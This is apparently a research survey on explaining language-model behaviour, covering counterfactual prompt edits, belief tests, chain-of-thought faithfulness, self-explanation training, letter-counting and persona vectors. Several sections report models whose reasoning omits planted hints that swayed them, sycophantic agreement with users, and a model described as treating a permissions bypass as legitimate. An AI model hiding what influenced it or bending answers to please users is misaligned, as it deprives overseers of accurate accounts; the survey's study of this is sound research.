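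### When one edit changes several things

CHIVE's third filter removes edits that obviously change more than one thing. Even a small edit can have this problem, as with "check your work" in the restaurant bill example.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Most of the changes after the swap therefore can't be put down to gender, although without this comparison they would have looked like evidence of gender bias. The swap may still have had some effect of its own, since the figures are compatible with a difference of up to about four points.

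They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens, because larger edits have larger effects. On one question about patients' care, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues used this baseline when they repeated part of MedPerturb (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025), which had found that patients' gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. The new tests used 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, and all 5 involved adding colourful language to the smaller model's prompts. Changing or removing the patient's gender never had a significant effect.

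Someone who runs the original prompt several times to rule out random variation could still mistake general sensitivity to wording for a specific cause. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 didn't clearly exceed the paraphrase baseline.

The stricter comparison can still detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than a paraphrase did. In a test with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, making a biography female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. That would turn a 50% chance into 38%, but the model was near 50% on few biographies, and the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. A tester who counted only changed answers might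 have dismissed a consistent bias.

A null result against this baseline doesn't mean the edit had no effect. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, 100 patient descriptions is a small sample, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Either problem would make a real effect harder to detect.

CHIVE requires a 50-point change, far more than the average effect of a paraphrase. But it looks for large effects on individual prompts, where harmless wording can also have a large effect, as "please" and "I order you" did. The Gemma result is convincing largely because several different pairs of neutral names all removed the error.

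An edit can also change what the model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper and varied only the prices of 40 grocery products in the prompt. When they had the model fill in missing details, a higher price also led it to assume that the shopper had paid more last time, rival products cost more and the product would take longer to expire. These assumptions are reasonable, since you can usually infer something about a shop from its prices, but they mean the experiment didn't change the price alone.

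The simulated shoppers were also less likely to buy when the price was very low, while about 1,000 real people asked similar questions bought more as prices fell. Stating the missing details created a new problem, because once the prompt gave a rival's price, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. This suggests that mentioning the rival made it too important in their choices.

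Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model that the price was chosen at random. With their new prompt, every GPT model they tested predicted real purchases more accurately, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers, while the old one told it to be a customer, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from revealing the experiment's design.

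Using a model to write the edits can introduce similar problems. *RATE* (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as how positive they were, and then reverse the change in a second rewrite. If the first rewrite had changed only that attribute, the second should have restored the original pattern of scores from a reward model, which rates responses during training. It didn't, so the rewrites had changed other things too. A practitioner could run the same check by having a model turn a polite prompt into a rude one and back again. If the restored prompt gives different results from the original, the rewrites changed something besides politeness.

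Software that optimises prompts makes it even harder to tell which change caused an effect, because it often makes several changes in one revision. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses such revisions statistically and adjusts for features of the original prompt, but it can't isolate the separate changes, so it calls its results associations. To learn why a revised prompt works better, a developer would have to undo the changes one at a time, and sometimes in pairs, as with "max" and "min".

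### From one prompt to the next

A well-isolated cause may still apply to only one prompt. The Gemma experiments show that misleading parameter names cause an error with randomNum, with or without the surrounding script. They don't show whether Gemma also misreads other functions with misleading names, which is what a programmer would want to know. Testing that would take perhaps 20 different functions, each with misleading and neutral names.

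Joshi and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind support claims about the average effect of a change over a set of prompts. The set therefore needs to cover the cases the belief is about. Someone who thinks Gemma relies too much on names should test many kinds of code, but someone who only wants a correct explanation of this script can just rename its parameters.

Some CHIVE investigations test prompts beyond the original. In one, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, which suggests the behaviour is specific to MATLAB. This evidence supports a broader rule than edits to a single prompt would, and it also shows where the rule doesn't apply.

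In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times, so position clearly mattered. The model might pick whatever comes first, or it might favour the first show only when that show is already popular. Putting an obscure show at the top would help to distinguish these explanations.

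A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* suggested that most lists of television shows in the training data start with the best one. If that explains the effect, presenting the list as a numbered ranking should strengthen it, and describing the list as alphabetical should weaken it. These edits would also show whether the cause extends to other lists.

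The causes CHIVE finds may not carry over to an agent that works on a large project for hours. CHIVE uses WildChat prompts of 400 to 8,000 characters, turns reasoning off in its main experiments, and cuts responses off at 500 tokens.

### Explaining answers by what a model believes

People often explain a model's behaviour by saying what it believes. If a chatbot advises a patient to get tested for kidney disease, the natural explanation is that it thinks the patient may have the disease. This explanation is broader than blaming a parameter name, because a belief should affect every decision that depends on it.

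Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model believes that a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease, that one number should predict its answers to several different prompts. The model should recommend screening if told to do so whenever the chance is at least 10%, but not if the threshold is 20%. It should also accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, but decline if the prize is only four points, because a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when the chance is above $1/(r+1)$.

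Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result. For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. One of the decision prompts offered a plain choice, and the other 12 set thresholds, bets or penalties for mistakes that should lead to matching answers.

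Smolin and Wilder then inferred a hidden degree of belief $z$, between 0 and 1, for each case. They assumed that the chance of answering yes to decision $j$ rises with $z$ according to

$$\ln\frac{P(a_j = 1)}{1-P(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ reflects how strongly its answer depends on the belief. The model's stated probabilities set the scale of $z$, so a $z$ of 0.15 corresponds to an average stated chance of 15%. The researchers estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to the rest.

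For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

The belief also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three ways of posing the decision and predicted the third, then did the same with the three subject areas. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even when the way of posing the decision and the subject area were both new. CHIVE's edits, by contrast, mostly establish causes for single prompts.

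In the best models, the answer to one question about the probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So asking a strong model for a probability is a good way for practitioners to predict its decisions on problems like these. With weaker models, the number is less informative and the wording of the decision matters more. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form.

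The test shows that "belief" is a useful summary of these answers, but not that the belief causes them. A simple risk calculator that adds up age, blood pressure and diabetes would also answer all 16 prompts consistently, and few people would say it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

A prompt edit could test the causal claim more directly. Suppose the threshold for screening is a 10% risk, and a model estimates a patient's risk at 8% and decides against screening. If adding a fact about the patient to the prompt raises the estimate to 15%, the decision should change too. Adding an irrelevant fact of the same length should change neither the estimate nor the decision. If the estimate rose to 15% but the decision stayed the same, the stated estimate would be a poor explanation of the decision.

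The method also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. We can't use it to test whether a model "viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate", because nobody has a set of 16 equivalent decisions that depend on that belief. Some claims like this may be testable the same way, but someone would first have to work out which other choices to expect from a model with that belief.

Even for simple facts, a model's belief may be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The probability a model gives in a new chat may therefore differ from the one that best predicts its decision in the original conversation.

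## Asking the model why it did it

When a chatbot gets something wrong, the easiest way to get an explanation is to ask for one. The user with the wrong restaurant total types "why did you get that wrong?" and receives an apology that attributes the error to the order in which the drinks were listed. This reply is a self-explanation, a model's account of why it gave a response. A self-explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually influenced the response.

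There is no obvious reason why a model's explanation of its own wrong answer should be accurate. The model writes the explanation the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time, with the conversation so far as its prompt. It can come up with a plausible reason for the answer, but so could anyone else who read the chat. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The reasoning a model writes before its answer might be more informative, because the answer depends on it at least in part. Most tests of faithfulness are done on this reasoning.

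### Planting a hint

To tell whether an explanation leaves something out, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They usually arrange this by planting a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say B. Ask the question again, starting with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
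3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to B.
4. Have a second model judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

If 30 of 100 answers change to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the professor in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because the hint didn't produce the answer it suggested.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version. Its hints give only wrong answers, to questions the model otherwise gets right. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. The paper also requires the reasoning to include a statement that the hint influenced the answer, since a model can mention a hint in passing.

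Random variation can still distort the score. Suppose a model would have picked B one time in five without any hint. Some of its switches to B would then happen by chance, and in those cases reasoning that didn't mention the professor would be correct. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single runs as definitive. Sampling each version of the prompt many times would largely solve the problem.

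Turpin and colleagues made the planted-hint test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts by suggesting an answer, or by giving worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning. Instead, they interpreted the evidence selectively to support the biased answer.

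### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write much longer working, so they have more room to mention a hint. But in a 2025 test by Chen, Benton and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints that appealed to the user's opinion were acknowledged 53.9% of the time, less often than most other kinds. This matters in practice because people often reveal the answer they hope for.

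These rates also depend on the scoring method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

Users often can't see a model's reasoning, and the visible answer mentions much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 changed answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A short answer leaves out most of what is in the reasoning, so these omissions don't necessarily mean that the models were holding something back, despite the paper's title. The test also used a keyword search, which can't distinguish "the professor says B, but I'll check" from an admission that the professor's opinion settled the matter.

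A user can also ask a model directly whether something influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) planted hints in questions for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials where the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's figures. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored made no clear difference. But when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they confirmed noticing the hint 99.4% of the time.

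Mehta concludes that the models noticed the hints at the time and chose not to report them. The follow-up doesn't show this, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model that had ignored it at first could find it when asked.

Mehta also tried telling models in advance to look for hints and report them. The models reported every hint, but also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials without any. That figure may be much too high, because the scoring software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted "I don't notice any hints" as a false report. Even so, telling models to look for hints is a bad way to find out what influenced an answer, because it changes the prompt. In Mehta's tests, it also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points.

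### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the planted-hint test counts leaving something out as getting it wrong. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so any explanation has to be selective. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by the hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots and let the model answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one 60% did. So the reasoning had helped to produce those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

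That is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation. A model might favour B because of the professor, then write an argument for B that settles the answer. A reader would still not know why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each hinted question 128 times to see how often at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 explanations. The two Llama models stayed below 50%, and more attempts barely helped when the hint was metadata or a visual mark. Zaman and Srivastava take the Gemma result as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it, and a user who reads just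 one will usually miss it. Someone who reads several may find a cause that the first one left out, but may also find stated causes that had no effect.

Another limit is that the test works only on models that follow hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this weakness is becoming less common as models improve, leaving the test with less to measure. The test also can't tell us much about ordinary explanations, where nobody has planted a hint.

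### Two results that seem to conflict

Harry Mayne led a study of ordinary explanations in 2025 and co-led another in 2026. The first concludes that self-explanations are unreliable, and the second argues for using them.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models what changes to an input would have changed their answers. In one task, a model was given a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. There were 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could run all 1,920 combinations and map where each model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a person's details so that its prediction would change, and checked in a new chat whether it did.

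The seven models' alterations worked 97% of the time on average but were often far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to alter cheaper houses so that it would price them above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the biggest house allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a large change is nearly certain to work, but it reveals almost nothing about how o3 judges prices.

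When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate in the income task fell to 36%. The models tended to change too little. Across all three tasks, they found the smallest working change only 15% of the time. Randomness doesn't explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of the failed changes failed with every wording. They also read 30 samples of a reasoning model's chain of thought and found that it never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

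*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the model an easier job. The model makes a prediction about, say, a patient's heart disease and explains it. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

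If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of every 30 errors, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that on principle it takes no active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

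Both results can be true because it is easier to identify roughly which details matter than exactly where the answer changes. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 22-year-old who left school at 16, and gives age and education as its reasons. A reader can guess that it would predict a high income for a 45-year-old with a degree. But both the reader and the model may be unable to predict whether the answer changes at age 29 or 34. The 2025 results show the same pattern, since the models nearly always changed the details in the right direction when there was no limit on the size of the change.

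The standards also differ. An explanation can count as useful in the 2026 test even if most of the errors remain, while a proposed change in the 2025 test either works or fails. The 2026 study also used newer models, which may be better at explaining themselves.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models aren't good at explaining their own behavior by default, developers could train them to be. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, plant a hint in the prompt and have a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what it would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then pushes the first model towards reasoning that leads to correct predictions and away from reasoning that doesn't.

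In one example, a person ate the last donut after their husband said he was saving it. The user thought this was no big deal, and the model agreed. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the user's opinion but didn't say that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, the model wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still gave in to the user, but a reader could now see why.

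The training raised the second model's score on planted hints by about 35 points. The score is $\sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$, where recall is the share of influential hints the model detects. On one set of logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting was much less effective than training. For one of the two main models, the best of several prompts asking for more faithful reasoning scored 25 points lower.

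The gain was only 2 points on general questions with no planted hint. The second figure is plain accuracy, so the two aren't on the same scale, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. With a planted hint, the model only has to learn to check for one kind of influence, whereas an ordinary question has no single influence to check for. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training, and learning to report hints in favour of an answer barely helped with hints against one. So a high score on planted hints doesn't show that a model will explain an ordinary mistake correctly.

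*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the reasoning aside and trains a model to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. In only 8.6% of cases, the untrained model said its answer would change, whereas in Karvonen and colleagues' test the same model almost always said it would. Without training, its yes or no seems to depend more on how someone asks than on whether the hint mattered.

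Training of this kind uses examples that describe how the model behaved before training. Training can change that behaviour, so the model could end up explaining an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this needn't happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour. It still drifted a little, but on hint questions where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, it drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

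The effect held even when all the training explanations described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Qwen could also explain behaviour that nobody had taught it to explain. After Guo and colleagues trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, it described the effect of hints on those answers with 90.5% accuracy. If these results hold more widely, developers wouldn't need to collect new explanations every time they update a model. So far, though, each model has learned to explain only one narrow kind of influence.

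### Does a model know something about itself that others can't?

People ask a model to explain itself because they assume it has inside information, or privileged access. Researchers usually test this by training the model and a second one on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts that behaviour better than the second does, it must be using something that wasn't in the examples.

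Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on CHIVE's prompt edits, but Li and colleagues found a large one on the hint questions. Qwen scored 83.4%, while a Llama model trained on the same examples about Qwen scored 58.1%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested the idea without training. It replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and measured how many errors each kind removed:

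| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful than another model's, and the paper presents this as evidence of privileged access. But another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the remaining tenth amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred. Any capable model that reads the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what makes a self-explanation useful.

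The results may conflict because the tests differ in how easily a model can take a shortcut. Asked what it would answer without a hint, Qwen can ignore the hint and work out the question again. Llama can do the same, but it will arrive at its own answer, and Guo and colleagues found that the correct explanations for the two models matched on only 53% of questions. Qwen could therefore outperform Llama without any access to how it reached its first answer. This shortcut is much harder to use on CHIVE's questions, where a model would have to work out a whole new response to an edited prompt.

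Other findings fit this account. When Guo and colleagues altered the trained model's activations, the changes that shifted its answer also tended to shift its explanation (a correlation of 0.89), as you'd expect if it was partly redoing the question. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, models learned to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so being similar to the model was enough. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than other models' temperatures, which fits because redoing a question wouldn't reveal the temperature.

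Whether a model has privileged access to itself also depends on the definition. For Li and colleagues, it means that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also requires information about the model's internal workings that nobody could reliably get from its behaviour. Redoing the question without the hint meets the first definition but not the second, because anyone can ask the model the same question without the hint and see what it says.

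### From an explanation to an edit

A model's explanation of its own mistake is a reasonable source of ideas for changing a prompt. If the chatbot says its total was wrong because the drinks came before the names, the user can move the drinks and run each version of the prompt 30 times, starting a new chat for every run. If the model gets 12 totals right with the original prompt and 25 with the edited one, the order very likely matters for this bill. If it gets about 12 right with both, the explanation has failed the test. An explanation like "I wasn't careful enough" doesn't suggest a specific edit, so the user should ask what change to the prompt would have prevented the mistake.

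An open question is better than "Was it the order of the drinks?", which invites a yes. It is also better to ask after the model has answered, because requesting an explanation can make a model perform worse, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest asking for a change that would definitely work, even if it is large, and then using experiments to make it smaller. A different model asked to read the conversation should produce ideas that are nearly as good, and perhaps some that the first model missed.

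Sometimes nobody can run the edit, perhaps because the company has withdrawn the model. The explanation then remains a guess, and it deserves about as much weight as a guess from another model that has read the same conversation.

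## Checking intuitive explanations against the model's internals

Some popular explanations are about what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. People say that chatbots miscount letters because they read tokens rather than letters, that "think step by step" lets a model do more computation before answering, or that a model is playing a character.

Researchers can check ideas like these by reading a model's activations, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. They can also intervene by changing the activations partway through the computation and watching the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate the difference with an example. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found a signal for Texas inside the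 model before it answered "Austin". This suggested that the model identifies the state first, but the signal could have been a by-product. When the researchers replaced it with a signal for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Do models miscount letters because they can't see them?

A model might receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, which are entries in its vocabulary, without receiving the individual letters. This is the usual explanation for errors like the claim by Google's AI Overviews in May 2026 that "Google" contains two p's. *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* (Shrivastava) reports that Google called counting within words a known challenge for language models.

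If language models struggle with spelling because tokens hide the letters, giving them the letters should help. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tests this by adding the spelling of each token to the numbers that represent the token. Models with 40 million to 800 million parameters improved on spelling tasks, and models trained this way could count the r's in "strawberry". This is good evidence that tokens make spelling harder to learn. But the models also improved on standard benchmarks, so some of the spelling gain may come from the models being better overall. All of them were also tiny by current standards.

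Models learn a lot about spelling from ordinary training, so the simplest version of the explanation, that the model has no information about letters, is wrong. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that researchers have to be careful when they measure this knowledge. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe that detected only length would still beat guessing.

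In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for letter counts inside Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama chose almost at random. Yet probes trained on the activations at the end of the word usually recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy, and they could still recover it when the model went on to answer incorrectly.

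So these models have the information but fail to use it. They may never have done the counting, since a probe trained on thousands of labelled words could add up clues that the model itself doesn't combine. The probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, which suggests that some of the information is lost before that point.

Datta and colleagues go further and conclude that the last few layers actively suppress the right count. The evidence for this is weaker. They tracked the model's preferred answer from layer to layer in about 100 examples that it got wrong, and the wrong answer has to end up ahead in such examples whether or not the last layers suppress the right one. A better test would be to switch off the suspect components and see whether accuracy improves. They leave attempts to fix the errors to future work.

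Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, studied the same question using the answers of seven models, not their internals, on words of 4 to 10 letters. If tokens cause the errors, accuracy might depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. For counting a letter, the correlation between a right answer and the number of tokens averaged only −0.05, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count. Tokens mattered more when the model had to say *where* a letter was. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, and the length of that token predicted its errors better than anything else they measured.

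The weak result for counting is less of a problem for the token explanation than it looks, because every word in the test consisted of tokens. If a model can't easily access the letters inside any token, the number of tokens in a word hardly matters. Other researchers have tried to make models process words letter by letter by inserting special characters into them, and have reached conflicting conclusions. Uzan and Pinter note that inserting these characters also makes the input longer and less like the training text.

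There is little systematic evidence about current models. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 counted two r's in "cranberry" instead of three. The article suggests that OpenAI may have coded a fix for specific words. But the strawberry question is so famous that the model could also have learned the answer from its training text, and one wrong answer about "cranberry" doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

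A counting error from September 2026 is harder to explain by tokenization. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's Voice mode wrongly says that "seventeen" contains three e's, spells the word correctly, and then repeats the wrong count. Spelling the word out should have fixed the error if the cause was that tokens hide individual letters, so the model probably either miscounted or simply repeated its earlier answer. An OpenAI employee explained that Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and hadn't passed the question to a stronger one.

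Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first, or to use code, reduces these errors. A reasoning model can spell the word in its hidden reasoning, so it should fail less often than a model that answers immediately. None of these news stories includes an error rate. People who need a reliable count can have the model run code.

### Does "think step by step" give a model room to compute?

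Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped early models much more than it helps current ones, and the theory about why it helped is unusually precise.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If an 80-layer model has to answer immediately, its calculation can have at most 80 layers of sequential steps. If it first writes 100 tokens of working, each token becomes input for the next, so the calculation can have about 8,000.

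*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyze what a model gains from writing intermediate steps. Without these steps, a transformer can solve only problems that break down into a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input is. Adding up a long column of numbers is one of these problems. Keeping track of five cups through repeated swaps almost certainly isn't, because each swap acts on the result of the one before, though this depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. If the number of written steps can grow with the number of swaps, a transformer can solve the cups problem too.

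These results concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights, not what it will learn in training. They also apply to problems whose size can grow without limit. Splitting a restaurant bill takes only addition, multiplication and division, which a transformer could in principle do in one pass. If a chatbot gets the bill right only when it writes out the subtotals, that is because it never learned to do the whole calculation in one pass, and the theory doesn't predict which calculations a model will learn to do that way.

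If reasoning helps a model only by giving it extra room to compute, meaningless text should help just as much. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by replacing a model's reasoning with dots, and found no improvement over answering at once. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots. They trained small transformers to detect whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On lists of 12, accuracy was 66% when the model answered at once and 100% when a row of dots came first. To learn this, the models had to be trained on worked solutions whose parts didn't depend on each other.

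Dots don't make the chain longer, though. The model can process them all in parallel, and it never writes down intermediate results, so its answer still depends on a chain of at most 80 layers. The dots add more places to check different combinations at the same time. The serial theory therefore predicts that dots could help with the list but not with the cups. The 2023 result counts against the simpler idea that any extra text gives a model time to think, but it doesn't test the serial theory.

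Newer models seem to benefit somewhat from filler without special training for it. In December 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5, when made to answer mathematics problems without reasoning, got 45% right without filler and 51% right when the prompt included filler such as a run of numbers. Repeating the problem helped about as much.

None of these experiments shows why ordinary written reasoning helps a large model. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, attribute the original discovery to patterns in the training text, where worked steps tend to accompany right answers. On this view, the phrase "let's think step by step" works because it leads the model to imitate text that is usually correct. Both explanations could be true, since the model could produce the steps by imitation and benefit from them through serial computation.

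If the model's reasoning can be switched off, a practitioner could put the correct subtotals from the restaurant bill in the prompt and ask for the total straight away. If this works as well as letting the model write its own working, the benefit probably comes from having the intermediate results available. If replacing the working with a row of dots also works as well, the model could already do the sum and needed only the extra token positions to compute it.

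### Does a model play a character?

Many AI researchers first read about this idea in "Simulators", a September 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. A model that predicts text has to predict what all kinds of people would write. The post compares the model to a simulator and the people to characters it simulates. On this view, asking what GPT-3 believes is a mistake, because the answer depends on whose words it is continuing. The post argues for a way of thinking about such models and includes no measurements of activations.

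Practitioners use the idea to explain why a prompt's tone or assigned role changes the quality of the answers. The Wharton result that models do worse when told to answer as a toddler fits the idea well, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that the models took the role as an instruction to do badly at physics.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for character traits in the activations of two small open models. For each trait, such as sycophancy, they wrote system prompts that encouraged it and others that discouraged it. They then averaged the activations over the responses that showed the trait and over those that didn't, and subtracted one from the other:

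$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations while a model was writing made it more sycophantic. The same method worked for malice and for making up facts. Training on flawed data also moved a model along these directions, and the size of the move predicted how much of the trait it picked up. Adding the direction *during* training reduced this effect, presumably because the model no longer had to learn the trait to fit the data.

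OpenAI researchers used a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, to study emergent misalignment, the wider bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code. Raw activations mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of just a few of them:

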